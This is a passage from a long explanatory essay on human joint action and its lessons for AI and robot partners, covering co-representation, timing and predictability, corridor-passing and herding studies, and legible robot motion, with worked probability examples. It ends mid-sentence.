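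The newer meta-analysis also tested moderators, which are features of a study that are associated with larger or smaller effects. It concludes that joint Simon effects "at least partly reflect social representations" of the partner. Moderators can show whether social features are associated with larger effects across many studies, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause, because experiments with different partners often also differ in their stimuli, seating or instructions. They also can't easily separate co-representation from referential coding where both predict a larger effect. Separating the two would take experiments like the one with the ringed finger, but with many more participants.

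### Larger groups and avatars

If people co-represented a partner automatically and without effort, they should be able to do so with several partners at once. Milward and Whitehouse (2025), in *Co-representation breaks down beyond the dyad in UK adults*, tested 200 people, alone or in groups of two to five. Participants sat in a semicircle, and each responded to one colour of ring on a hand that pointed towards one of five seats. Only participants in pairs were more accurate when the finger pointed at them. Milward and Whitehouse had expected co-representation to last in groups of up to four, because conversations tend to split up in larger groups.

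Milward and Whitehouse call this evidence tentative. Almost everyone was nearly always right, which left little room for differences in accuracy. Response times did not show the same limit. People were slower overall when the finger pointed elsewhere, but this slowdown did not reliably depend on whether they were alone, in a pair or in a larger group. An earlier pilot study also found some evidence of co-representation in groups of three. If the limit is real, someone supervising several AI agents could not rely on co-representation to keep track of their tasks.

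People may represent a partner's part even when the partner is not in the room. In *Effect of virtual interactions through avatar agents on the joint Simon effect* (Harada, Arima and Okada, 2025), pairs of students sat in separate rooms and wore virtual-reality headsets. Each controlled an avatar with a box-shaped head and body, and touched a virtual button when their own colour appeared. In the first experiment, their response times averaged 805 milliseconds when the colour appeared on their own side and 821 when it appeared on their partner's. Harada and colleagues concluded that the avatars produced a joint Simon effect.

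However, the same people had shown a 10-millisecond difference when they did the task alone, and the 6-millisecond increase with a partner was well within the range of chance. A second experiment with 44 people also found no reliable difference between working alone and with a partner. Showing a marker where the partner was looking did not change the effect either. The experiments therefore give little evidence that the partner's avatar made a difference, and no direct evidence about AI, since a person controlled each avatar.

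### Do people co-represent an AI partner?

The psychological question of whether people co-represent an AI partner is separate from the design question of whether an AI should co-represent people. For example, a person might co-represent a robot that has no information about that person.

In some experiments, the joint Simon effect depended on what people believed about a machine partner. Dolk and colleagues' review describes a 2008 experiment in which Tsai and colleagues told people that their unseen partner was either a human or a computer. A computer program gave the partner's responses in both cases, but the effect appeared only when people thought they were working with a human. In 2012, Stenzel and colleagues had people share the task with a humanoid robot. They told some participants that the robot could see the targets and decide by itself when to press the button, and others that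 it was under passive control. Only people who thought the robot acted on its own showed a reliable effect.

Later findings differ on how human the partner has to be. Harada and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment in which Sahaï and colleagues found the effect with human partners but not with machines. In 2022, Ciardo and colleagues found it with a humanoid robot even when an algorithm controlled the robot, perhaps because this robot looked more human than earlier ones. Bouquet and colleagues compared human and robotic partners in 2024 and concluded that the partner's perceived humanness made no difference.

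Experiments with artificial hands produced a similar disagreement. Stenzel and Liepelt (2015), in *Joint Simon effects for non-human co-actors*, describe an early study in which people showed the joint Simon effect with a human hand on a screen but not with a wooden one. In a later study, people showed the effect with the wooden hand if they had first watched a clip of Pinocchio behaving like a human. Other participants, who controlled a wooden hand themselves, showed the effect with a wooden partner but not with a human hand. This suggests that similarity between the partners mattered more than whether either looked human.

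Stenzel and Liepelt noticed that the studies also differed in how the partner moved. The wooden hands took turns, pressing only when their own stimulus appeared, while Dolk's cat waved continuously. The hands were also images on a screen, while the cat was a real object. In four experiments, Stenzel and Liepelt showed every partner on a screen and varied how it moved. People showed the effect with a cat, a wooden hand and scrambled patterns, and the effect was no larger with a human hand. It was larger when the partner took turns than when the partner moved continuously.

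Some of the conflict probably comes from small samples. Stenzel and Liepelt list comparable studies with between 16 and 38 participants. When an effect is only a few milliseconds, a study of this size can easily detect it with a human partner and miss it with a robot, even if the two effects are the same size. The safest reading is that a nonhuman partner can produce a joint Simon effect, and that believing a machine acts intentionally can increase the effect in some settings.

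None of this shows that people automatically keep track of a software agent. The robots and hands in these experiments had a place beside the participant and a button to press, while an agent that edits files has neither. For such an agent, it would be more useful to know whether people remember what their partner is trying to do.

In *What's Yours Is Mine*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied co-representation in human pairs. Each person searched a screen for pictures from their own category, such as animals or plants, and a trial succeeded only if both people answered correctly. In a surprise memory test afterwards, people recognised their partner's targets better than pictures that neither person had been looking for. Three days later, they still remembered these targets better, and they searched more efficiently after switching targets with their partner. The unsought pictures in the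 first experiment included clothes and furniture, which may be less memorable than animals or plants, but a second experiment using only inanimate objects found the same advantage. Remembering a partner's goals could help a person take over an unfinished task, but these results don't establish that people would remember an AI agent's goals equally well.

### Theory of mind and partner models

Co-representation differs from theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone. Suppose two people share the Simon task, and one wrongly believes that the rules have changed. A partner who represents only the original rule will expect the correct response, whereas one with theory of mind can predict the mistake.

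There is also some evidence that co-representation does not depend on advanced theory of mind. Dolk and colleagues report that a 2005 study found a normal joint Simon effect in autistic adults, though they could all pass at least basic tests of theory of mind. Miss and colleagues gave the drawer task to children aged two to four. The youngest showed the strongest effect, and children with better theory of mind did not show more co-representation. If the drawer task does measure co-representation, the results with monkeys suggest that co-representation may be an early and fairly undemanding way of handling a shared task.

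A partner model also differs from co-representation. It could be a statistical summary of the partner's past behaviour or a detailed simulation of their reasoning, and an agent can have one and choose not to use it. Co-representation, by definition, affects a person's own performance even when they would do better to ignore the partner.

### Should an AI co-represent people?

The best argument for building co-representation into an AI is that it would help the AI predict people. An agent that has identified the rule its user is following can predict what the user will do next and prepare to take over the user's part. If the agent can already do that part, it can base these predictions on what it would do in the user's place, without collecting much data about the user first.

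The best strategy in the joint Simon task is to ignore the partner, and people who co-represent the partner do slightly worse. Copying a partner can also get in the way in everyday life. When someone holds out a mug by its handle, for example, the other person needs a different grip to take it (Sartori, 2014). Miss and colleagues argue that successful cooperation depends on switching between merging one's own perspective with the partner's and keeping the two apart. The children and marmosets were the most flexible at this. Both used mutual gaze to help them switch, and the children also talked to each other.

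The interference may come from the way people represent actions. Novembre (2012), in *Distinguishing Self and Other in Joint Action*, points out that if people represent another person's action in the same way as their own, they have to work out whose action it is. A program can avoid this problem by labelling its prediction of the user's next step as the user's and keeping it separate from the process that chooses the program's own step. A neural network trained as a single system may not keep the prediction and that process separate, so its developers should check. They could give the agent a task in which the partner's rule is irrelevant, change that rule, and see whether the agent's own errors change.

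A more serious danger is that the agent will predict its partner accurately only when the partner thinks the way the agent does. Suppose an agent and a user both file receipts in a shared folder. The agent assumes that the user would put a hotel bill under "travel", as it would, but the user files everything by client. When the agent finds nothing under "travel", it may conclude that the bill is missing and ask the hotel for another, or claim the expense twice. Simulating the user in more detail would not help if the simulation still used the agent's filing rule.

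The joint Simon task reveals little about this problem because participants never have to discover that a partner follows an unfamiliar rule. In the standard version, one person responds to squares and the other to diamonds, so anyone who knows their own rule also knows their partner's. Even in the experiment with the ringed finger, which used two different kinds of rule, the researchers chose both and kept them fixed within each condition.

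An agent can still use its own rule as a first guess if it is ready to abandon that rule. Suppose it starts out 80% confident that the user files by type of expense and gives a 20% chance to filing by client. It then sees the user put a train ticket in a client's folder. Someone who files by type might do this 5% of the time, and someone who files by client 90% of the time. The agent's confidence in its first guess should fall from 80% to about 18%. If it had started out certain, no evidence could have changed its prediction.

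An AI therefore does not need human-like co-representation, which involuntarily affects people's performance. When it has to predict its partner's part, it needs a model of the partner that can learn a rule different from the AI's own.

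## Predicting a partner and adapting in time

A partner model is useful only if its predictions arrive before the agent has to act. Duet pianists face this constraint at every note. *Interpersonal predictive coding in piano duets*, the review mentioned earlier, explains that a pianist hears a partner's note only once it has sounded, and then needs time to notice a discrepancy and correct for it. By then the next note may already be starting. Partners who only react to each other will therefore be late, so they also have to predict. The same review reports that transmission delays of roughly 10 to 40 milliseconds can disturb the timing of pianists who play over a network.

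### What, when and where

In *Prediction in Joint Action*, Sebanz and Knoblich (2009) divide the problem into predicting what a partner will do, when, and where. When two people change the linen on a bed, for example, each wants to know *what* the other will start with, the pillow or the blanket. They must lift and lower the blanket together to spread it, so each has to predict *when* the other will move, or the blanket may slip from someone's hands. Each also needs to predict *where* the other will be, so that they take opposite ends and don't collide.

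Someone can get one of these predictions right and another wrong. A football team may agree before the match how it will try to score, but the striker still has to reach the ball within a few hundred milliseconds. Which predictions matter depends on the task. An agent editing a shared document mostly needs to predict what its user will change next, while a robot helping to carry a table needs all three predictions.

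### Forward models

People make similar predictions about their own bodies. When someone plans a movement, a forward model in their motor system predicts how the movement will feel, look and sound, and when those sensations will arrive. Sebanz and Knoblich use this to explain why people cannot tickle themselves, since the brain filters out a touch that matches its prediction.

They propose that people use the same system to predict others. Watching a partner reach for a cup activates the observer's own representation of that action. The observer's forward model then predicts how the movement would continue, and the observer applies this prediction to the partner.

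If this is right, people should be best at predicting someone who moves exactly as they do. Researchers have tested this using recordings of people's own actions. In a 2001 experiment that Sebanz and Knoblich describe, people watched only the first part of a dart throw and predicted where the dart would land. They were more accurate with videos of their own throws than with someone else's. In 2007, Keller and colleagues found that pianists kept better time with a recording of their own playing than with another pianist's.

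A simpler explanation for the piano result is that two performances by the same person have similar timing whether or not anyone predicts anything. The dart result is harder to explain this way because the observers were not throwing. However, *Temporal coordination between performing musicians* (2011) points out that most of the evidence for action simulation came from studies with recorded partners. A live partner may be adapting at the same time, which changes the problem considerably.

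People predict their own actions better than other people's, so a forward model should become less accurate as a partner's movements become less like the observer's own. If a robot arm moves at constant speed and then stops abruptly, a person who expects it to slow down as a human arm would will misjudge when it arrives. Differences in decisions cause a separate problem. The person may predict the arm's path to a plate perfectly, yet not foresee that the robot would choose the plate over the glass.

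Strong expectations about a partner can also make people less responsive. The piano review describes a study in which pianists who had rehearsed their partner's part adjusted less when the partner's timing departed slightly from what they expected. One interpretation is that they treated the surprising notes as unreliable. An AI with an overconfident partner model could make the same mistake and discount evidence that its partner does things differently.

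Partners may not always need to simulate each other. Sebanz and Knoblich suggest that they can instead learn a model of the joint result, much as a windsurfer learns which adjustments keep the board upright without predicting the wind and the waves separately. In an experiment by Knoblich and Jordan (2003), two people tried to keep a circle on a moving target. One had a key that accelerated the circle, and the other had a key that slowed it down. With practice, pairs did as well as individuals who controlled both keys, but only if they heard a tone whenever their partner pressed a key. Even partners who attend to the joint result seem to need to know which changes the other one caused, and when.

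### Making oneself predictable

People can also make themselves easier for a partner to predict. In *Making oneself predictable* (2011), Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues had pairs press keys either at the same moment or in close succession, without continuous information about each other's movements. Each person's timing varied less from trial to trial than when they did the task alone, and the pairs whose timing varied least were the best coordinated. Pairs who worked side by side on independent tasks showed no such link.

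People also responded faster, but this seems to have been only a way to make their timing steadier. *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* (Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, 2013) reports that variability in timing in the earlier study still predicted coordination after controlling for speed, and that the same was true in a new task.

Why steady timing can replace a model of the partner follows from a short formula. If *A* and *B* are the times at which two partners act, the variance of the gap between them is

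Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is high when the partners tend to be early together and late together. They can therefore reduce the variation in the gap either by tracking each other, which raises the covariance, or by each becoming steadier, which lowers their individual variances. If each person's timing has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and neither tracks the other, the gap has a standard deviation of about 141 milliseconds. If each person reduces their own standard deviation to 60 milliseconds, the gap's falls to about 85. Tracking alone would achieve the same reduction if their times had a correlation of 0.64.

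In a new task in 2013, people coordinated both by tracking their partner and by keeping their own movements steady. Twenty-four students, in pairs, steered cursors around an obstacle and tried to reach a target at the same moment. In one condition, a board hid the partner and the partner's screen. People moved faster and less variably when they could not see their partner, and they were just as well synchronised. Vesper and colleagues then shuffled one partner's trials and recalculated the gaps between the partners' arrival times. Shuffling removes any tracking from trial to trial but leaves each person as steady as before. The gaps grew in both conditions, but they grew more when partners had been able to see each other, so people had relied more on steadiness when their partner was hidden.

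They still had some information, since a tone sounded whenever either of them arrived. This matters because low variability does not guarantee good timing. If someone always arrives 200 milliseconds late, their timing doesn't vary, but their partner can correct for the delay only after noticing it.

People also use this strategy in tasks other than key presses and cursor movements. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* cites evidence from a range of joint tasks, including joint grasping, where leaders vary their movements less so that followers can predict them. Leaders can also use a different strategy, which is to change the shape of a movement to make it more legible. An AI agent may be able to keep steady time without hurrying, which is probably better because a very fast partner is hard for a person to follow. Steadiness should also help when the person's conventions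 differ from the agent's. If a robot always lifts on "two" and its partner expects to lift on "three", the first lift will go wrong, but the person can then learn the robot's timing because it stays the same.

### Two good adapters in a corridor

Steadiness has another advantage, which shows up when two people meet in a corridor and block each other. Suppose that each independently switches sides with probability *p*. They get past only if exactly one of them switches. Either the first switches and the second stays, or the reverse, so the probability of clearing the block is

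*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is never more than one half, which it reaches when *p* = 0.5. Being more willing to give way makes matters worse beyond that point, as the following cases show:

| First person switches | Second person switches | Block clears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 80% of the time | 32% |
| 80% of the time | Never | 80% |

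Two people who are each good at adapting can still fail when paired. For example, someone who yields 80% of the time does well opposite a person who holds course, but badly opposite someone who yields just as often.

Better prediction doesn't necessarily help. If the other person will switch with probability *q*, switching clears the block with probability 1 − *q* and staying clears it with probability *q*, so it is best to switch when *q* is below one half and stay when it is above. But if both people reason this way and both expect the other to stay, both switch and remain blocked. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* describes the same problem in two robots, each with an internal simulation for predicting the other. They approached head-on and kept sidestepping into each other's way, as human pedestrians do.

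Pedestrians usually pass each other without trouble, and they don't choose sides at random. Warren and Fajen, who study how people steer while walking, told Euronews (2018) that the dance results from a delay. Each person sees the other move but needs a moment to change direction, so both can be committed to the same side before either can respond. Warren tried to reproduce the dance in a laboratory and failed, which suggests that it depends on unlucky timing. In *A model of the sidewalk salsa*, Siebinga writes that no existing model described how the dance arises, and presents one that can reproduce it. He hopes such models will help mobile robots decide what to do in these encounters.

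Partners avoid the problem when one adapts more than the other. In the jumping study, only the person with the shorter jump adjusted. The piano review describes research on drum ensembles in which players influenced each other's timing to different degrees. In simulations, this uneven pattern could outperform both equal influence and having everyone follow a single leader.

Having a robot hold its course and let people walk around it works only if people know that it will do so. Suppose a visitor believes that robots should always make way for humans, and therefore steps aside only 10% of the time. If the robot never steps aside, the block clears only 10% of the time. The robot should at least slow down, and should change its policy if the person keeps standing there. It should also avoid reversing its decision at every step, because the visitor needs steady behavior to respond to.

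### Herding with artificial partners

In herding games, players have to decide which way to move, as people do in corridors, and also which animals to go after. They steer around a virtual field and drive the animals into a pen, but the animals run away from anyone who gets close. Two players therefore have to divide the animals between them and keep out of each other's way.

In *Human social motor solutions for human-machine interaction in dynamical task contexts*, Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues (2019) built an artificial herder from a mathematical model of how human pairs coordinate. People working with the artificial herder performed as well as pairs of people, and most did not realise that their partner was artificial. In *A comparison of dynamical perceptual-motor primitives and deep reinforcement learning*, Rigoli, Patil and colleagues (2022) trained novices using agents modelled on expert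 herders. Novices learned as well from these agents as from human experts, and people preferred these agents to ones developed with reinforcement learning.

These studies show that a human-like herder can be a good partner, but not how much of the benefit comes from moving like a person and how much from choosing like one. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, a manuscript of November 2026, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues held movement constant and varied only how the artificial partner chose cows. They analysed data from 62 students, each of whom herded three, four or five virtual cows with an artificial partner. All the partners used the same steering model, based on human movement, which guides the herder to a spot behind the chosen cow and then towards the pen, avoiding the other cows and the other player.

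The partners had three different ways of choosing which cow to chase:

- **A human-derived rule (22 students).** Seen from the centre of the pen, the herder takes the cow whose direction is closest to its own. If two cows are nearly in line with the pen, it fetches the farther one first and collects the nearer on the way. It generally leaves cows that are closer to its partner.
- **Self-play (20 students).** A neural network practised with copies of itself. It earned rewards for penning cows and lost points for delays and escapes.
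- **Human-sensitive training (20 students).** The same kind of network, with the same rewards, practised alongside the rule-based herder as a stand-in for a person.

The rule came from observing people who herded alone. In the doctoral thesis *Collective decision making in multi-agent systems with applications to human-AI interaction* (bin Kamruddin, 2024), the rule matched the order in which people took three cows on 79% of trials. In a follow-up with layouts designed to distinguish it from similar rules, it matched on 72% of trials.

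The researchers compared every herder with 21 human pairs who had played the same layouts. One score measured how closely a herder's sequence of cows matched those of the people, and another measured how much of its path lay where people usually went. Both run from 0 to 1. The artificial herders differed as follows:

| Comparison | Choices, 3 cows | Choices, 4 cows | Choices, 5 cows | Paths, all trials |
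|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule above human-sensitive | 0.014 | No reliable difference | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| Rule above self-play | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Human-sensitive above self-play | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | 0.031 | 0.049 |

The rule-based herder was the most human-like. Choices differed most with five cows, when there was the most to decide. Although the steering was identical, the paths differed because the herders chose different cows.

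The students' own behaviour changed much less. Their paths were about equally typical with all three partners, and so were their choices with three or four cows. With five cows, they chose more like people in human pairs when they worked with the rule-based herder than with the human-sensitive one, a difference of 0.052. Those paired with the self-play herder did not differ reliably from either group. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues had instead predicted that self-play would produce the least typical human behaviour. They speculate that some students saw the human-sensitive herder as highly capable and let it choose. The result also depends somewhat on the analysis. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, bin Kamruddin found that students with the human-sensitive herder made less typical choices than those in both other groups, and that this did not depend reliably on the number of cows.

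All of these scores measure similarity to human pairs rather than success. The paper does not compare how quickly the teams penned their cows or how many escaped. A pair could score low because it had found a better way to herd. The rule-based herder also had an advantage in this comparison, since its rule came from human choices in the same game. The "human-sensitive" network trained with that rule and never with a person, so its result is only weak evidence of what training on real human behaviour could achieve.

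### Does a predictable agent have to be human-like?

People can predict many things that behave nothing like them. For example, they can tell when a lift's doors will close without imagining themselves as the lift. Human-like behaviour has the advantage of being predictable at the first meeting, before the person has learned the agent's habits. This is very useful for a robot that meets hundreds of strangers a day, but much less so for an assistant that works with the same user for a year.

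The herding experiment cannot show how much human-likeness contributes by itself, because the rule-based herder was also consistent, always making the same choice in the same situation. A better test would add a herder with a consistent but unusual rule, such as always taking the cow farthest from the pen. In the solo experiment, this rule matched only 19% of the orders people chose. Researchers could ask participants to name their partner's next cow after one, five and twenty rounds, and record how long each team took. If people soon predicted the unusual herder as well as the human-like one, consistency would be enough to make a partner predictable when people have time to practise.

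Designers of a human-like agent also have to decide which human it should resemble. Most people in the solo experiments treated two cows as a group if the angle between them, seen from the pen, was below some limit between 15 and 25 degrees. The artificial herder used a limit of 20 degrees, so it treats two cows 22 degrees apart as separate. A partner with a limit of 25 degrees treats them as a group and may expect the artificial herder to fetch the farther one first. The artificial herder could estimate its partner's limit from their first few choices and adopt it. It should then keep to that limit for a while, because the partner may be adjusting too, and if both keep switching to each other's previous limit, their limits will still differ.

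## Signalling through action: legible and predictable behaviour

Steady behaviour helps a partner predict when something will happen, but the partner may also need to know what will happen. *Understanding others’ distal goals from proximal communicative actions* gives the example of two people carrying a sofa. The one walking forwards sees a staircase behind the one walking backwards, and might exaggerate an upward movement with the sofa to let the other know about the stairs. The lift still moves the sofa, but its extra height is meant to inform the partner.

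Psychologists call this kind of change to a useful action signalling, or sensorimotor communication. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues, in *The body talks*, distinguish it from information that people give off unintentionally, and from gestures and speech. On the stairs, the differences look like this:

| What the front carrier does | Does it move the sofa? | Is it meant to inform? |
|---|---|---|
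| Lifts only as much as the step requires, and the partner feels it (a cue) | Yes | No |
| Lifts higher than the step requires (a signal) | Yes | Yes |
| Nods towards the stairs (a gesture) | No | Yes |
| Says "step" (a spoken message) | No | Yes, in a shared language |

It can be hard to tell a signal from a cue by watching. Pezzulo and colleagues found that most studies of coordination do not clearly separate the two. Asking whether the actor intended to communicate helps with people but is difficult to apply to a machine. A more practical test for both is whether the change in behaviour would disappear if the partner could not perceive it.

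### When only one partner knows the target

To study signalling, researchers usually give one partner information that the other lacks. In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013) seated seven pairs of strangers opposite each other. Each person had a bottle-shaped object with a narrow top and a wide base, and partners had to grasp their objects at the same moment. One person, the leader, heard a tone that meant "top" or "bottom". The follower heard only "same" or "opposite", so had to work out where the leader was reaching. The two could not talk, and nobody told them that they had different roles.

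Leaders exaggerated parts of their movement and varied it less from one trial to the next. Followers tended to copy the leader's movement, even when they had to grasp the other part of their object.

*Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) describes a similar result from a task in which pairs moved to a series of targets and only one partner knew which target came next. These leaders raised their hands higher on the way to far targets than to near ones, which helped their partners anticipate the target. But people might raise their hands higher for longer reaches even when acting alone, so *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2024) included a solo condition. Sixty-five people pressed a start key and then one of four target keys, first alone and then for a fictitious partner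 in the next room. They believed this partner could hear the keys but not see them.

When people thought they had a partner, they took longer to reach the target key and held it down for longer, especially when the key was far away. They also raised their hands higher, although a partner who could only hear them would not have benefited. The extra height therefore does not count as a signal, and researchers cannot assume that everything people do differently with a partner is communication. Everyone did the solo condition first, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the changes.

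In another version, all four keys were equally far away but in different directions. People held the upper-left key for the shortest time, then the upper-right, then the lower-left, and the lower-right for the longest. Zhang and colleagues attribute this order partly to left-to-right reading and partly to Mandarin, in which words for "up" and "down" also express "earlier" and "later". *The body talks* describes signalling as needing no prior convention, though it allows that culture may matter. A convention does seem unnecessary for "a longer sound means a longer reach", which people can work out from moving their own arms. But a listener who speaks another language might not guess that a long sound means "lower right".

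People also signal when both partners know the target, if they can see each other. In *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination* (Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016), 16 pairs did a synchronised cursor task like the one described earlier, and they too relied on steady timing when they could not see each other. When they could, their paths curved more, and the average area between the path and a straight line rose from 115 to 125 square centimetres. Pairs with larger and more consistent curves arrived closer together in time. But pairs were not reliably better synchronised when they could see each other, so steady timing had worked about as well.

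There is less evidence about when leaders stop signalling. In *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions*, Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) found that leaders shaped their signals according to how earlier rounds had gone, and that signalling improved the pair's later performance. In Pezzulo and Dindo's (2011) computational model, the better-informed partner stopped signalling once the other became less uncertain. It is still unclear whether people stop for this reason.

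### What a signal costs and what it gains

Signalling takes effort, because an exaggerated movement is longer or more awkward than an efficient one. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo propose in *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (2013) that people weigh this effort against how much the signal helps their partner recognise the action. Partners who care about the joint result will sometimes put more effort into their own part to make the whole task easier.

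In simplified form, the signaller chooses a strength of signalling, *w*, that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

*J*(*w*) = *D*(*S*<sub>*w*</sub>, *M*) + *h*(*θ* − *P*<sub>*w*</sub>).

*M* is the range of movements the person would normally make to reach the goal, and *S*<sub>*w*</sub> is the range when they signal with strength *w*. *D* measures how far the two differ and serves as the penalty for signalling. *P*<sub>*w*</sub> is the probability that the partner will recognise the goal, which the signaller estimates by simulating the partner. The partner needs a confidence of *θ* to decide, and a second penalty, *h*, grows as *P*<sub>*w*</sub> falls further below that level. If the partner would recognise the normal movement anyway, signalling increases *D* and barely reduces *h*.

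To produce a signal, the model draws movements from the normal range and tends to reject those that would also fit another goal. In simulations, the resulting movements differed most from normal ones near the start, where the paths to the two goals overlapped, and a simulated observer recognised the goal sooner.

Pezzulo and colleagues also fitted the model to recordings of leaders in a bottle-grasping task, who had raised their hands more to reach the top and lowered them more to reach the bottom. The model reproduced these movements much better with signalling than without it, and best when the strength of signalling changed during the reach. A model with an extra adjustable setting will usually fit better, so this is only modest support. Leaders may have signalled less later in the reach because the follower had already understood, or because exaggerating near the end could have made them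 miss the bottle. The recordings don't show which explanation is right.

The theory also predicts that, when there are three or more possible actions, the exaggeration needed depends on which ones the partner is considering. A volleyball player needs to exaggerate differently if a partner is unsure whether the pass will go left or to the centre than if the partner is unsure between left and right. In the simulations, an action needed a larger and longer change to stand out from one alternative than from another. A player who guesses wrongly which alternatives the partner has in mind may therefore stop signalling too soon. The model also assumes that both partners associate the same movements with the same goals, which is often false when one of them is a machine.

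### Predictable behaviour can be hard to read

Roboticists distinguish between predictability and legibility. Behaviour is predictable if it matches what an observer expects who already knows the goal. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In symbols, predictable behaviour maximises P(movement | goal), the probability of the movement given the goal, while legible behaviour maximises P(goal | movement). Bayes' rule connects the two:

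P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) / P(movement).

Suppose the sofa carriers reach a landing where they could turn left or right. The front carrier wants to go left, and the partner initially thinks that both directions are equally likely. The front carrier can walk straight on until the turn or swing the sofa out to the left early. The partner's beliefs depend on how likely each path seems under each goal:

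| Path and partner | P(path \| left) | P(path \| right) | P(left \| path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Early swing, read as intended | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Early swing, read by an experienced mover | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With equal priors, the last column is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. For the direct path, this is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. The early swing is less predictable, since only 20% of left turns would begin that way, but more legible, because hardly any right turns would. It raises the partner's confidence in a left turn to 0.2 / 0.22, or about 0.91.

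The experienced mover takes the same swing to the left as a sign of a right turn, because people who carry long furniture often swing it out to one side to get it round a corner on the other. For this partner, the probability of a left turn falls to 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The front carrier's extra effort has left the partner worse informed than if the carrier had walked straight on.

An agent that doesn't know which kind of partner it has can work out whether to exaggerate. Let *r* be the probability that the partner reads the swing as intended. The average confidence in the true goal after a swing is 0.91*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), which exceeds the 0.6 from the direct path only if *r* is above about 0.56. The swing also takes effort, so the agent should require a somewhat higher *r* than that. If it swings and the partner starts to turn right, the agent learns something about how this partner reads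 movements.

### Which intention to show in a hallway

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested legible robots with people who had to walk past them. Forty-five people went back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them at 0.33 metres per second. Each person did this with five versions of the robot. All of them planned about three seconds ahead, avoided collisions and tried to reach the far end, but they differed in what else they tried to show:

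- **No legibility.** The robot did not try to show anything.
- **Goal-based legibility.** It tried to make clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- **Fixed passing side.** It signalled left or right, chosen at random in advance.
- **Adaptive passing side.** It predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other.
- **Social Momentum.** It detected on which side the two were beginning to pass and exaggerated its movement in that direction.

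To measure how early each encounter was settled, Goyal and colleagues calculated at every moment how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They then found the point after which this distance stayed above 0.8 metres, and measured the time from there to the closest approach. A longer time means that the two had settled on a way past each other earlier. The researchers also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot did:

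| Version of the robot | Time before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Rated competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Fixed passing side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Adaptive passing side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Goal-based legibility | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

People also changed speed less abruptly with all three robots that signalled a passing side than with the other two. They rated Social Momentum and the adaptive robot as more competent than the rest and less demanding to walk with than the goal-based robot. One person complained that the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style", and others complained that the goal-based robot "ignored my location".

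Goal-based legibility failed because it clarified the robot's destination, while the person in front of the robot wanted to know on which side it would pass. The 2013 theory would predict this failure. A robot rolling down a hallway is plainly heading for the far end, so P(far end | movement) is already close to 1 if it goes straight. The most legible path here is therefore also the most predictable one, and a robot rewarded for legibility has a reason to stay on it. But going straight down the middle fits left and right equally well, which leaves the person with a 50% chance of guessing the side correctly, while an early move to one side can show which way the robot will pass.

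However, people's ratings of the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go" did not differ reliably between the five robots. The wording may partly explain this, because people knew where every robot was going. Goyal and colleagues added the timing measure only after seeing this result, so the timing result needs to be confirmed in a new study.

The timing measure also cannot show by itself that people understood the robot, because the predicted distance grows when the robot moves aside early, even if the person has noticed nothing. Social Momentum, which had the best time, also made the widest and earliest sideways movements. The robot with the fixed side gives somewhat better evidence for signalling, because its side did not depend on the person or on local passing customs and it still did much better than the robot with no legibility. But it also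 moved out of the middle. A fairer comparison would include a robot that moves aside just as far but later, or one that moves aside while the person is looking away.

### Pedestrians who are not paying attention

Many pedestrians are looking at a phone or talking, and Goyal and colleagues model this inattention as a weaker response to evidence. In their formula, doubling the inattention setting would lower a confidence of 0.91 in the true goal (odds of 10 to 1) to 0.76 (about 3 to 1).

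In their second study, 45 new participants met three of the robots while walking, listening to a recorded passage and answering questions on a phone. Encounters again settled earliest with Social Momentum (2.35 seconds before the closest approach), then with the adaptive robot (1.78 seconds) and last with the robot that had no legibility (0.81 seconds). People changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with the robot that had no legibility, but their ratings of the three robots did not differ reliably.

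These times are longer than in the first study partly because distracted people walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11, and so took longer to close any given gap. The longer times don't mean that distracted people understood the robot sooner. The robots also did a larger share of the avoidance. Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that distraction increased or reduced its benefits. Either people can respond to a robot's movement with little attention, or the robot avoided them enough that they didn't have to respond.

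### Showing a user what the robot has understood

Signalling a destination makes more sense when the partner is unsure about it. This happens in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers the person's goal and helps. If a cup and a box of tissues lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell from an efficient movement towards the tissues which one the robot has chosen. The user may keep steering unnecessarily, or notice a wrong choice too late.

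Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, built a robot that uses its movement to reveal its guess. At each moment, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

*λL*(*a*) + *Q*(*a*).

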